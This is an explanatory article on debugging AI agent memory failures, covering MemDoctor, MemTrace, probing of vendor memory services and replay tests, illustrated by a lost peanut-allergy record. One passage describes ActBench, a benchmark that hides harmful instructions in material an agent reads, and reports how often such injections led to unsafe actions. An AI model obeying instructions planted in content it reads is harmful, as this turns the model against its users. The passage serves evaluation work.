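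It is also an indirect clue, because the method examines the final call, and the record was written in a different call sessions earlier. An investigator who has the logs can instead compare the record with the conversation and see directly whether the fact is missing from the record.

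## Tracing one wrong answer back to its source

An investigator with full logs can look for the needed fact at each stage of memory and find where it disappeared. In the case where a note about Thai food replaced the peanut allergy in record 17, suppose the user mentioned the allergy in session 3 and the harness merged the two notes in session 9. Suppose also that in session 20 the agent had five records in its prompt, including record 17, and suggested satay.

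Once the screening checks have ruled out a grading mistake, a chance error and a model that can't use the fact, the investigator looks for the allergy in four places, starting with the one closest to the answer.

1. **The records in the prompt.** None of the five mentions peanuts or an allergy, so the model didn't have the fact when it wrote the menu.
2. **The rest of the store.** No other current record mentions it either, including those the search ranked too low for the prompt.
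3. **Earlier versions and deleted records.** Version 1 of record 17 states the allergy and version 2 doesn't. The log shows that the merge in session 9 produced version 2.
4. **The original conversation.** The message from session 3 confirms that version 1 was accurate.

The merge lost the fact, so the source stage is compress. Other findings would have pointed to other stages:

| Where the correct fact first turns up | Source stage |
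|---|---|
| In the prompt | Use |
| In a current record outside the prompt | Retrieve |
| Only in a deleted or expired record | Store |
| Only in an earlier version of a record | Compress |
| Only in the conversation | Write |
| Nowhere | None, because the user never stated it |

A record that reads "careful with nuts" doesn't count as stating the fact. If a question needs several facts, the investigator has to trace each one separately.

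*HoMe* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates nearly the same order of checks for memories kept as files. Its harness saves the files to Git, a version-control system, after every session. If the final files lack a fact, a model finds the session where the user stated it and reads the changes from there onward. In the allergy example, the changes saved after session 9 would show that a line about Thai food replaced the one about peanuts. Like any checkpoint, though, a save doesn't show which operation within the session made the change.

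### Missing a record that is there

The second step is easy to get wrong, because a retrieval fault looks like a write fault if the investigator overlooks a record that is still in the store. *EvalMem* (2026) reports how often this can happen, using LoCoMo questions whose evidence was known to be in the store. A search that used only the question missed the evidence 29.8% of the time. Adding the text of the original evidence to the search cut this to 11.3%. Adding repeated searches with varied queries, such as names, dates and paraphrases, cut it further to 4.4%.

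The investigator should therefore search for "peanut" and "allergic" as well as "dinner menu". Provenance makes this easier, because it leads directly to any record made from the message in session 3.

An investigator can also follow the same links forwards to find what else used the damaged record. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a graph for this purpose. It connects user inputs, steps and memory records, and marks which record replaced or came from which. The graph works only if the agent logs these links as it runs.

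### A model that checks its own memory

MemDoctor, a method by Jiang and colleagues, automates the backward search. The model that built the memory also does the checking after every answer, without seeing the gold answer or knowing whether its own answer was right.

1. The model lists up to four facts that the question needs and looks for each in the records it was shown. If they are all there and support its answer, it reports no fault. If they support a different answer, the fault is in use.
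2. If a fact is missing, the model reads lower-ranked records, ten at a time, down to rank 50. Finding the fact there points to retrieval.
3. If the fact is still missing, the model reads earlier versions of the records. Finding it there points to an update.
4. If none of these texts states the fact correctly, the fault is in writing.

The harness then repairs that stage, and the model answers again. This repeats for up to three rounds, and the model keeps notes on what it found, what it repaired and how the answer changed.

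To claim that a fact is in memory, the model has to name the record and copy its exact words, or name the image that shows the fact. The program accepts the diagnosis only if it can locate that evidence. For an image, a separate model call is given only the image and the claim, and checks whether they match.

In one test, the researchers had removed a figure from a record, leaving the claim that a well-placed warehouse can cut lead time "by a significant amount". When asked how much, the model repeated those words and then rated its answer as well supported. A separate check found no amount in this or any other record. The program therefore overrode this rating and had the record rewritten from the conversation, which restored the figure of 20–40%.

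Jiang and colleagues adopted this stage-by-stage design after a simpler first version failed. That version told the model that its answer was wrong, gave it the whole memory trace and asked which stage was at fault. On 215 failures, the model picked the answer stage in 74% of its first diagnoses. With yes/no questions excluded, because knowing that an answer is wrong gives away the right one, the resulting repairs fixed 32% of failures. Just asking the model to answer again, step by step, fixed 31%. An early version of the stage-by-stage design fixed 60%.

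### What the checks repaired and broke

Jiang and colleagues tested MemDoctor with a 4-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks of conversations with images.

| | Mem-Gallery | MemLens |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,711 | 195 |
| Accuracy before | 72.71% | 51.8% |
| Accuracy after | 75.63% | 55.4% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 94 of 467 | 10 of 94 |
| Correct answers broken | 44 of 1,244 | 3 of 101 |

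On Mem-Gallery, MemDoctor repaired 94 wrong answers and broke 44 correct ones, a net gain of 50. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gain, because if the 138 changes had been equally likely to help or hurt, the two counts would typically differ by about 12.

The gain was uneven across question types. Scores rose by 27 points on questions that ask whether a statement conflicts with the conversation, and these questions account for about 22 of the net gain of 50. Scores fell by 4.3 points on questions the agent should decline to answer, because later rounds overturned correct refusals.

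These results don't show that the diagnoses were right, since answering again can fix a failure without any diagnosis. In Fang and colleagues' tests of MemPro, a second run with nothing changed corrected a third of the wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues made a better comparison in a further experiment. They attached MemDoctor to two existing memory systems, MuRAG and A-Mem, and compared it with Reflexion, which lets the model reflect on its answer, search again and answer again without locating the faulty stage or editing the memory.

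| Memory system and benchmark | Original accuracy | With Reflexion | With MemDoctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuRAG, Mem-Gallery | 75.2% | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| A-Mem, Mem-Gallery | 65.8% | 67.7% | 67.3% |
| MuRAG, MemLens | 44.1% | 48.7% | 51.8% |
| A-Mem, MemLens | 43.6% | 45.6% | 47.7% |

On Mem-Gallery, locating the faulty stage gave almost the same results as Reflexion. On MemLens, it scored 2 to 3 points higher, a difference of only four to six questions.

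A more direct test used 247 failures that the researchers had caused themselves, so they knew which stage was at fault. The model had up to five rounds to diagnose each failure, and from the second round on it was told that its earlier diagnoses were wrong. It named the right stage in 67% of cases, but this measure is generous because a correct diagnosis in any round counted. In rounds two to four, about 60% of its diagnoses still named the answering stage.

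Recovering the correct answer is weak evidence that the model diagnosed the fault correctly, because it often did one without the other. When a record had lost a fact, the model located the fault in 68% of cases but recovered the answer in only 30%. When a record contained a false value, it located the fault in 57% of cases but recovered the answer in 67%.

**False records.** Checking the cited evidence can't expose a false record, as with the mislabelled wallflower. When the model wasn't told that the answer was wrong, it found no fault in two-thirds of the failures caused by false values.

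The model also attributes a failure to writing whenever it can't find a needed fact, so it can misdiagnose the failure if it looks for the wrong fact. Some MemLens questions ask for a count or sum across several sessions. In 22 of these failures, the model listed the total as the needed fact instead of the items that make it up. The total isn't in any record, so 18 of the 22 failures were attributed to writing.

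### Following the fact forward

MemTrace, the method of Deng and colleagues, searches in the opposite direction, from the conversation towards the answer. It looks for the earliest decisive faulty operation, the first one whose correction would fix the answer if every later step worked perfectly. A language model judges from the execution graph whether each operation fits this definition. Deng and colleagues don't make the correction and replay the run, because one early correction could mean rerunning hundreds of later interactions, and a later step might still fail.

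**Choosing where to start.** A long history contains too many messages to follow them all, so MemTrace combines the question with the gold answer and searches the original messages, once by matching words and once by meaning. It merges the two rankings and puts the question and the top eight messages on a list to explore. The list holds at most 16 items, which leaves room for new ones.

**Exploring.** The model takes the earliest item on the list and inspects every operation that read or produced it. If an operation worked correctly, the model adds the relevant outputs to the list and moves on. It stops when it finds the fault or after 200 steps. To save space, it can preview an operation without its data, page through long texts or search within them.

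For the allergy, the list would start with the message from session 3 and the request for a menu. The model inspects the message first and finds that the extraction recorded the allergy correctly, so it adds version 1 of record 17 to the list. Next it inspects the merge in session 9, which read version 1 and produced a record without the allergy. It stops there and doesn't need to inspect the search in session 20.

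This works only if the first search finds the right message. When the search used the gold answer, the top eight results contained 90% of the source messages on LoCoMo but only 39% on RealMem, a benchmark with more open-ended questions. Across all the datasets, the figure was 70% with the gold answer, 60% with the question alone, and 62% with the question and the agent's own wrong answer. The gold answer would matter a lot for a request like "Plan a dinner menu for Friday", which has little in common with a message about peanuts.

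MemTrace-OBS is a search-based variant that drops the links between operations. It turns each operation into a block of text, sorts the blocks by time and lets the model search them by keyword, as a coding agent searches a large codebase. This takes less compute and suits systems whose graph is little more than a long chain.

### A benchmark of 160 failures

To test these methods, Deng and colleagues labelled 160 failures, 40 from each of four memory systems. One system keeps up to 32,000 tokens of the conversation in the prompt. Another, called RAG below, searches raw chunks of the conversation. The other two are Mem0 and EverMemOS. Three people labelled each failure independently and discussed any that a majority vote couldn't settle.

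The labellers used seven error types. Five correspond to the stages of memory: extraction, update, deletion, retrieval and response. The other two are mistakes in the benchmark's question, answer or evidence, and mistakes by the grader. While collecting the 160 failures, the labellers set aside another 67 benchmark mistakes and 3 grader mistakes, so about 30% of the 230 apparent failures were not caused by the memory system.

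The labels are uncertain. Two labellers disagreed in 3% to 46% of cases, depending on the pair, and most often on Mem0 and EverMemOS. The labelling software could also show them an automatic method's guess, which may have biased some labels towards that guess.

The researchers compared MemTrace and its variant with a simpler method that gives the model the log as one flat text. The first five columns of figures show how often each method named the exact faulty operation, and the last shows how often it named the error type.

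| Diagnosing model and method | Full history | RAG | Mem0 | EverMemOS | All: operation | All: error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, flat log | 5.0% | 27.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 13.13% | 31.88% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, MemTrace-OBS | 3.3% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 9.38% | 20.00% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, MemTrace | 4.2% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 2.5% | 14.17% | 36.46% |
| GPT-5.4, flat log | 0.0% | 52.5% | 5.0% | 17.5% | 18.75% | 51.88% |
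| GPT-5.4, MemTrace-OBS | 7.5% | 87.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 46.25% | 53.75% |
| GPT-5.4, MemTrace | 20.0% | 65.8% | 59.2% | 7.5% | 38.13% | 54.38% |

Even the best method, MemTrace-OBS, named the wrong operation in more than half the cases. Its 46.25% accuracy depends heavily on its results on RAG, which stores chunks unchanged and so can fail only in retrieval or response. On the other three systems, its accuracy averaged about 33%.

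The error-type scores are less informative. With GPT-5.4, all three methods scored between 52% and 54%, a difference of at most four cases. A method can also name the right error type without finding the faulty operation. On EverMemOS, MemTrace named the right type in 55% of cases but the right operation in only 7.5%.

The methods tend to make different mistakes. With the flat log, which lacks many of the early operations, the model tends to pick faults near the end of the run. With MemTrace-OBS, the model often searches for words from the gold answer and goes straight to retrieval or response. GPT-4.1 mini then easily mistook records that only resembled the evidence for the evidence itself, so it treated the retrieval as successful and wrongly concluded that extraction had lost the fact. Following the links from the original message avoids some of these mistakes, which helped on Mem0, where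 many faults occur during extraction or updating.

Better starting information improves the results. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the exact source messages and a short description of each memory system, MemTrace named the right operation in 58% of cases, up from 44%. This test left out the system that keeps the history in the prompt. A stronger model helps even more. Changing from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.4 raised the overall figure from 14% to 38% for MemTrace and from 9% to 46% for MemTrace-OBS, so newer models will probably do better still.

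With GPT-5.4, MemTrace used an average of 1.88 million tokens and 4.1 minutes per failure. MemTrace-OBS used 0.30 million tokens and about one minute, and the flat log used 1.17 million tokens and 0.9 minutes.

### Turning diagnoses into repairs

A method that often misdiagnoses single cases can still help a developer who combines many diagnoses. Deng and colleagues tested this by using MemTrace's diagnoses to rewrite Mem0's prompts for extracting facts, updating records and answering questions. After each diagnosis, a model suggested changes only to the prompts involved in the faulty operation. Three rounds using three LoCoMo conversations raised accuracy on the other seven from 59.08% to 66.70%.

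Without the diagnoses, the same procedure lowered accuracy to 44.73%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of a precise diagnosis, because the optimiser received only the answering step but had to rewrite all three prompts. It had no evidence about how the extraction and update prompts had failed. A fairer comparison would also give it the other stages, without identifying which one was at fault. MemTrace also had the source messages and a description of Mem0, which may not be available for production failures.

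Combining diagnoses can also reveal a shared cause. In one Mem0 failure, the assistant had given the user a list of music venues in Portland, and the user later asked about the last one. Mem0 had saved nothing, because its extraction prompt limits storage to facts from the user's messages. The same restriction explained missing recipes, itineraries and workout plans. A developer who looked only at the venue question might have treated it as an isolated extraction error.

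Xu and colleagues build this grouping into their method. One model diagnoses each failure separately, and another groups the diagnoses by cause and prioritizes the causes behind the most failures. This limits the damage from any one wrong diagnosis. In one group, several chunks of the same long transcript had crowded other sources out of the search results. The repair limited how many results could come from one file.

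### Choosing between the two methods

| | MemDoctor | MemTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of search | From the answer back to the conversation | From the conversation forward to the answer |
| Gold answer | Not needed | Needed, above all to choose where to start |
| Diagnosing model | The same model that built the memory | A separate model, which has to be a strong one for the best results |
| What the harness must log | Record versions and search ranks | The full execution graph |
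| Result | A stage, and usually a record to repair | One operation and its error type |
| Cost | Extra model calls after every answer, right or wrong | With GPT-5.4, 0.3 to 1.9 million tokens per failure |
| Typical mistakes | Accepting a false record as evidence, or blaming writing for whatever it can't find | Starting from the wrong message, or (in the search-based variant) jumping to late operations |

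MemDoctor's 67% and MemTrace's 54% can't be compared directly. MemDoctor counts a correct stage in any of up to five rounds, on failures the researchers caused. MemTrace requires the right error type in a single diagnosis, on failures that occurred naturally.

The choice between MemDoctor and MemTrace depends mostly on whether anyone knows the right answer. In a live system, usually nobody does. MemDoctor can still run, but it will change some answers that were already correct. For a known failure, such as the satay menu, the investigator can write a gold answer ("a menu without peanuts") and use MemTrace if the harness recorded a graph. In either case, the investigator should confirm the diagnosis by reading the named record and the original message.

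### When more than one thing went wrong

The merge in session 9 may not be the only fault behind the satay menu. Even if it had kept the allergy in record 17, a search for "dinner menu" might still have ranked the record too low to reach the prompt. The backward search can't show this because it stops at the merge. Deng and colleagues' definition has the same limit because it assumes that every later step works perfectly. It counts the merge as decisive even if the menu search would have failed anyway, so a developer who repairs only the merge may get the same menu again. The developer has to restore the record and repeat the menu search to check whether it also fails.

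Two faults can also occur independently. Suppose the user is cooking for a friend and mentioned in an earlier session that the friend is vegetarian, but the harness never recorded it. A suitable menu now requires both fixing the merge and adding the missing record. For such cases, Deng and colleagues' extended definition uses a smallest set of operations instead of a single one.

MemTrace could search for such a set by noting the first fault, ignoring everything downstream of it and continuing through the list, but the researchers haven't built this yet. MemDoctor traces each needed fact separately but makes only one repair per round, so it would need at least two rounds. Jiang and colleagues planted only one error at a time, so their tests don't show how well this works.

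*EvalMem* can assign several causes to one failure. For each question, it checks separately whether the store contains the fact, whether the search returned it in usable form and whether the model can answer from the gold evidence. Across seven memory systems, it found storage faults in 7.7% of LoCoMo questions, retrieval faults in 22.1% and answering faults in 6.5%. These add up to 36.3%, but the systems answered only 31.9% of the questions wrongly, so some failures must have had faults at more than one stage.

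The method averages about 8 model calls and 47,000 input tokens per question, far fewer than MemTrace, but it identifies only the stage and type of fault, not the operation responsible. It would also miss the hidden search fault in the allergy case, because it doesn't count a failed search as a fault when the fact is absent from the store.

Research on agents more generally suggests that several errors per failure are normal. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) examined logs from customer service, coding and web research tasks, and found an average of 2.0 errors per customer service log and 6.2 per web research log. Of the 391 errors, 33% were root errors, 40% had spread from earlier ones and 27% had made existing errors worse. There were 130 root errors and 125 failures, or about one root error per failure, but this average doesn't show how many failures had two or more. The tasks didn't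 test long-term memory, so the proportions may differ there.

People can also agree on what happened but disagree about which step to blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this disagreement is often legitimate, because a task can have more than one good strategy, so it asks for a list of possible faulty steps, each with a reason. For the satay menu, one reviewer might blame the merge and another might blame the agent for planning a meal without asking about allergies, since correcting either could have kept the peanuts off the menu.

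## Diagnosing a memory service that cannot be opened

Tracing a wrong answer to its source requires record versions and search logs, and a developer who buys memory as a service may get neither. The vendor extracts, merges and stores the records on its own servers. The developer sends in conversations and questions, and sees the context the service returns and the answer a model writes from it. Some functions show even less. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) point out in *HEAMS* that one function in the memory product Hindsight returns a finished answer without the memories behind it.

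The customer can still ask the service further questions, known as probes, whose answers they already know.

### What the vendor will show

Some vendors let customers read stored records as well as search them, so it is worth checking for this before writing any probes. AgentCore Memory, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), extracts and merges memories itself but lets customers fetch the resulting records. AWS's *List memory records* describes a call that lists the records in one part of the store without a semantic search. If the peanut allergy appears in that list but never in the search results, the search is at fault.

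Mem0's hosted service can return a record's history, including its old and new text and the conversation that led to each change. This history would show a note about Thai food replacing the one about the allergy. But looking up the history requires the record's identifier, so it can't help with a fact that never became a record.

Asking the service to describe its own memory is less reliable. Goel and colleagues loaded conversations into five memory systems and asked an agent what the memory contained on a given topic. A judge scored the replies on whether they were complete and accurate, gave sources, and made nothing up. The systems scored between 65.9% and 84.0%.

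In commercial assistants too, a fact missing from the visible memory list or summary may still be in the memory. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, told five assistants 83 personal details about invented users, then deleted the chats but kept the saved memory. Asking about one detail at a time revealed 21 percentage points more of the details than the visible memory list, and 19 points more than a general question such as "What do you remember about me?" For ChatGPT, the general question revealed 31% of the details, the visible list 40% and the specific questions 71%. OpenAI warns in *Memory in ChatGPT* that the memory summary may omit details.

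### Direct and indirect questions

A direct question can also make a memory look better than it is. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) planted 125 personal facts in a long conversation history. They asked for each fact directly, then made a request that depended on it without mentioning it. In one case, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a macaron recipe, which normally contains almond flour.

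The best of six memory systems recalled every fact when asked directly, but none applied the facts in more than 14.4% of the indirect requests. When the fact was already in the prompt, the same model applied it in 84.0% of those requests. The direct answers show that the memory contained the facts, and the 84.0% result shows that the model could usually connect them to the requests. The remaining explanation for most of the failures is the search, which brought the fact into the prompt in at most 12% of the requests.

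These percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues discarded the 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks in which the fact resembled the request. A correct answer to an indirect question also doesn't prove that the memory worked. One system answered 8.8% of the requests correctly, although the fact reached its prompt in only 0.8% of them.

### Deriving the right answer from recorded facts

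Many questions depend on several facts and on intermediate conclusions that no record states. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that checks each of these separately. The researchers first write every event as a formal fact or rule. A program in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from facts by rules, then computes the correct answer and saves the derivation, a graph that links the answer through its intermediate conclusions to the events. After that, the researchers turn the events into the ordinary text that the memory system reads. The people and places are fictional, so a model can't answer from what it learned in training.

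One example asks how many of Vera's 2026 business trips go outside her home country. The history contains these facts:

- Vera is based in Ashfell, a city in Corvia.
- Trip-Anser goes to Lunmar, in Meleth.
- Trip-Ibex goes to Halewick, in Drossel.
- Trip-Grus was also going to Halewick, but in July a new booking moved it to Corby, in Corvia.
- Vera made no other trips that year.

Three rules complete the derivation. A trip's country is the country of its destination, Vera's home country is the country of the city where she is based, and a trip is foreign if the two countries differ. The correct answer is two. Deriving it takes nine of the example's eleven records, none of which contains the answer itself. The other two records are the cancelled Halewick booking and a chat remark that Vera is abroad more than at her desk.

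### Asking about each fact twice

When the final answer is wrong, Gao and colleagues ask about the facts and conclusions behind it in two ways. The *inherited* version gives the answering model the context that the service returned for the larger question. The *targeted* version sends the smaller question to the service as a new query. Comparing the two gives three kinds of failure:

- **Ungathered:** the answer is right when the question goes to the service directly, but wrong with the context for the larger question.
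- **Unretrievable:** the service can't supply a recorded fact or rule even when asked for it directly.
- **Misderived:** the model gets a conclusion wrong even when asked directly, although it can answer correctly about every input to that conclusion.

When a fact was not gathered, the fault is usually in the retrieval stage, and when a conclusion was wrongly derived, it is usually in the use stage. When a fact cannot be retrieved, the fault could be in writing, compression, storage or retrieval.

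The procedure for finding where an error begins works down from the answer:

1. Start with the wrong final answer and the context that the service returned for it.
2. Using only that context, ask the model about each immediate input to the answer.
3. If an input is wrong, send the question about it to the service to get a new context, and repeat step 2 for its own inputs. Do this for every wrong input, because an answer can have several faults.
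4. Stop at an item that is wrong although all its inputs are right, or that has no inputs. The error begins there.
5. Use the answer to the direct question to decide which kind of failure it is.

The model's answers are only indirect evidence of what the context contains, because the model can miss a fact that is in the returned text. It would then look as if the service had never gathered that fact. A customer who can see the context should read it as well.

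### Vera's third trip

Suppose the service answers three instead of two. The probes give these results:

| Question | Correct answer | With the context for the larger question | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Vera's home country? | Corvia | Corvia | Not needed |
| Which country is Trip-Anser in? | Meleth | Meleth | Not needed |
| Which country is Trip-Ibex in? | Drossel | Drossel | Not needed |
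| Which country is Trip-Grus in? | Corvia | Drossel | Not needed |
| Where does Trip-Grus go? | Corby | Halewick | Halewick |
| Which country is Corby in? | Corvia | No answer | Corvia |

The country of Trip-Grus is wrong because both of its inputs, the location of Corby and the destination, are wrong. The location of Corby is ungathered, because the service returns it when asked. The destination is unretrievable, because the service returns the cancelled booking both times.

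Two recovery tests then check which of these faults matter. In both, the model rebuilds the count from the bottom up, working out each conclusion again from its inputs. *Self-evidence recovery* uses the service's own answers to the direct questions. These answers now place Corby in Corvia but still give Halewick as the destination, so the model can't determine which country the trip is in, and the count remains wrong.

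*Gold-evidence recovery* also replaces the wrong recorded facts with the correct ones. With Corby as the destination, the model places Trip-Grus in Corvia and counts two foreign trips, so a better search for Corby's location would not have been enough without the current booking.

### What Gao and colleagues found

The full benchmark has 1,503 questions about travel, shopping and degree planning. Four memory systems answered between 30.41% and 48.30% of them correctly. BM25, a standard method that ranks text by the words it shares with the question, reached 58.28%. The same answering model scored 79.84% when given the whole history and 96.01% when given only the supporting events, so most of the loss came from what the memory systems supplied.

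Much of Mem0's shortfall against BM25 may come from how little text it returned, which a customer can often change with one setting. Each system returned 15 items, but BM25's were whole sessions, while systems such as Mem0 return short extracted facts. In a separate test on 400 questions with equal limits on context length, Mem0 scored 77.25% and BM25 78.75%.

Gao and colleagues ran the full diagnosis on a smaller set of questions. A wrong answer can contain more than one kind of failure, so the three failure columns add up to more than 100%.

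| System | Facts returned when asked directly | Rules returned when asked directly | Wrong answers with an ungathered item | With an unretrievable item | With a misderived item | Repaired with the system's own answers | Repaired with correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 90% | 17% | 78% | 56% | 22% | 33% | 39% |
| Cognee | 93% | 84% | 70% | 57% | 30% | 52% | 65% |
| MemoryOS | 80% | 76% | 85% | 65% | 15% | 35% | 50% |
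| LightMem | 56% | 8% | 61% | 83% | 9% | 9% | 48% |
| BM25 | 94% | 92% | 67% | 62% | 38% | 62% | 67% |

Between 61% and 85% of the memory systems' wrong answers involved information that the system could return when asked for it directly. For Cognee, splitting the question into smaller ones and combining the answers fixed about half of the failures. A customer can do this without the vendor's help, although Gao and colleagues used the known derivation to decide how to split each question.

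LightMem gained little from this, because it often couldn't supply the facts at all. Mem0 returned most facts but few rules about matters such as refunds or spending. A customer who tested only facts would miss that weakness.

The percentages fit a sample of 40 questions, with 18 to 23 wrong answers for each memory system. The range of 61% to 85% would then run from 14 of 23 to 17 of 20, which is too few cases to rank the systems. It is also puzzling that 61% of Mem0's failures remained unrepaired in the recovery tests even with correct facts, since the same model answered 96% of the full set correctly from the original events. Rebuilding the answer one step at a time may introduce its own errors.

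### What probing cannot separate

Probes can't show whether the service never wrote a fact or stored it but can't find it. Gao and colleagues conclude that LightMem loses evidence when it first processes the history, but a stored record that no query reaches would produce the same results. Similarly, the outdated booking for Trip-Grus could mean that the service never recorded the change or that it ranks the older record above the newer one.

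A customer can narrow this down by rephrasing the question. One correct answer can show that the fact is stored, but repeated failures don't prove that it is missing. Asking again later can also help. If the service returns the allergy the day after the conversation but not six months later, it must have written the fact, and something later removed it, altered it or made it harder to retrieve. If the vendor provides a full list of records, the customer can check whether the fact is in the store today.

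The method also needs a derivation of the correct answer, which a live incident usually lacks. For the satay menu, a customer could write one by hand, noting that the user is allergic to peanuts and that satay sauce contains them. But the customer would have to know that the user had mentioned the allergy, so they need their own copy of the conversations they sent. A request for the best restaurant in town has no single correct answer to derive, and the benchmark leaves out subjective preferences like this, along with open-ended planning.

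Probes also test the memory as it is now, and it may have changed since the failure. The context the service returned at the time is better evidence, if the customer saved it.

### Building a small probe set

A customer can get around the missing derivation by planting invented facts in a test account. Spencer (2026) describes a good order of work in *Ground Truth First*. Spencer scripts the facts first, then has a model write them into chats and emails, checks that each fact appears in the text, and takes the questions and answers from the script. Another model then tries to answer every question with access to all the text. In one round, 215 of 220 questions passed. The other five depended on claims in other people's emails, which the model declined to treat as fact.

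For example, a user mentions a peanut allergy in one session. In a later session, the user describes a caterer's three sauces, which have made-up names. Tavel contains peanuts, Morrin contains sesame and Quenby contains yogurt.

| Probe | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "What am I allergic to?" | Peanuts | The allergy is unretrievable |
| "What is in each of the caterer's sauces?" | Peanuts, sesame and yogurt | The ingredients are unretrievable |
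| "Which of the three sauces can I eat?" | Morrin and Quenby | If the first two answers were right, the search or the model's reasoning failed |
| The third question with both facts in the prompt and the memory off | Morrin and Quenby | The model or its instructions are at fault |
| "What is my shoe size?" | The user never said | The model invents answers, or the memory contains something false |

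If the third answer is wrong, the customer can ask the first two questions again, this time giving the model the context that the service returned for the third. Wrong answers suggest that the search didn't gather the facts, while right answers suggest that the model failed to combine them. The customer can't do this if the service returns only finished answers.

The next session can mention that the caterer now makes Morrin with peanut butter. The correct answer becomes Quenby alone, although the new message mentions neither the allergy nor which sauces are safe. Gao and colleagues found that memory systems correctly updated 82.4% of answers when a new record stated the new value, but only 41.1% when the change had to be inferred, as it does here.

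A probe can change the memory it is meant to test. Asking "Am I still allergic to peanuts?" gives the service another chance to record the allergy, so the question shouldn't contain the answer. ChatGPT's temporary chats can use existing memories without adding to them, if the user chooses that option at the start. Mem0 has an optional setting that ranks recently used memories higher, so a direct question could help a later indirect one succeed. It is safer to ask the indirect question first, or to restore the test account between probes.

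A new fact may take time to become searchable, so a probe sent too early can make it look lost. *RECON* (2026) waited 60 seconds after loading data into Hindsight and 600 seconds for Supermemory.

The customer should ask each question several times, and ask again as the history grows. In Spencer's tests, a memory with a fixed size limit scored 81% after three weeks of history, compared with 76% for a graph-based one. After nine weeks, it scored 78% and the graph-based memory scored 90%. With 40 independent questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. That many questions can show that a service loses most of its rules, but can't reliably separate two vendors with close scores.

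## Testing a suspected cause by replay

A trace or a set of probes identifies a suspected cause. For the satay menu, it is the merge in session 9, which dropped the peanut allergy from record 17. The record's versions show that the merge lost the fact, but not that the loss caused the menu. The search in session 20 might have missed the record anyway, or the model might have suggested satay even if it had seen the allergy. The investigator can settle the question by replay, returning the agent to an earlier point, putting the allergy back and letting the agent plan the menu again.

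### Why a transcript can't show a cause

Most explanations of agent failures come from a person or a language model reading and labeling finished transcripts. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that such labels can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that happened alongside it. For instance, the MAST list of failure types includes verification failures, which its creators also found in many successful runs.

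For example, Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed runs from ActBench, a benchmark that hides harmful instructions in the material an agent reads. When an attack led to an unsafe action, the instructions had come from an online service's response 84.9% of the time. That share doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the tasks delivered their instructions that way. After adjustment for the type of attack and risk, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses, but the 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference.

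Finding a merged record in the prompts for 85% of wrong answers is not evidence that merging caused the errors if 85% of all prompts contain one. Even if merged records were more common in the prompts for wrong answers, the cause could be something else, since long histories contain more merges and are also harder to search.

Some methods, including MemTrace, define the cause as the step whose correction would change the outcome, but have a model judge this from the log. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, made the corrections instead. They asked 13 models to read failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office and propose one replacement action for each run. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate of agreement with the other models on which step to replace, but ranked eighth by how much its replacements improved the agent's success rate. Replacements at the step that most other models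 chose did help more, raising the success rate by 48.1 percentage points on average, compared with 30.5 points for replacements at other steps. But a model's rate of agreement was only loosely related to how much its replacements improved the success rate, and the models' improvements were too close to rank reliably.

### How to run a replay

1. Restore the agent as it was at the start of session 20, including its memory store, the data its tools use, its prompts and the model version.
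2. Make two copies in a test environment, where the agent can't send a real email or place a real order.
3. In one copy, change record 17 back to "User has a life-threatening peanut allergy". Leave the other copy unedited as a control.
4. Let the agent continue several times from each copy, with the same request and settings.
5. Compare how often each copy leads to a menu with peanuts.

effect of the edit = share of wrong answers without the edit − share with it

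Suppose the unedited copy produces a peanut dish in four of five runs and the edited copy in none of five. The effect is 0.8. If the edit made no difference, all four peanut dishes would come from the unedited copy only about 2% of the time. With two peanut dishes instead of four, the chance would be 22%, so the investigator would need more runs.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) tests a suspected cause by keeping everything before the decision fixed and editing only what the model sees at that point. It points out that rerunning the whole history with the correction in place takes a lot of resources, and that the results are hard to interpret because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change.

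The starting point also determines what the replay tests. A replay from session 20 tests whether the content of record 17 affected the menu. To test whether the merge caused the failure, the replay has to start at session 9 with a correct merge and repeat the later sessions, because a later merge might have lost the allergy anyway. This longer test needs more runs, since random differences build up over the extra sessions.

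### Why the unedited copy matters

Agents often succeed on a second try. Canale and Soulis restored failed runs at a random step and had the agent repeat its original action. The agent then succeeded in 27.7% of continuations, even though the benchmark contained only failures that had recurred. They therefore compare every proposed correction with five continuations from the original action at the same step.

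In one run, the agent had sent an incomplete email. Nine models proposed a better email at that step. After each of these, the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five after the original email. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. None of those continuations succeeded, compared with three of five after the original refund, so this correction seems to have made the agent less likely to succeed.

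*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule, with no control run in which the step is left unedited. It tries three replacements for a step and treats the step as the cause if any of them turns failure into success. If an agent recovers without any edit in 28% of continuations, at least one of three continuations will succeed about 63% of the time even when the step was harmless. In three of the four benchmarks, a model predicted the outcome of the replacement instead of running it. Only 201 of the 555 repairs came from the fourth benchmark, where a program ran the result.

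### What to change

Restoring the lost fact is one of several useful edits. Each answers a different question.

| Change | In the allergy case | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Put the allergy back in record 17 | Would a correct record have prevented the failure? |
| Removal | Delete record 17 | Does the answer depend on this record? |
| Planted error | Take the allergy out of a run that succeeded | Can this kind of fault cause this kind of failure? |
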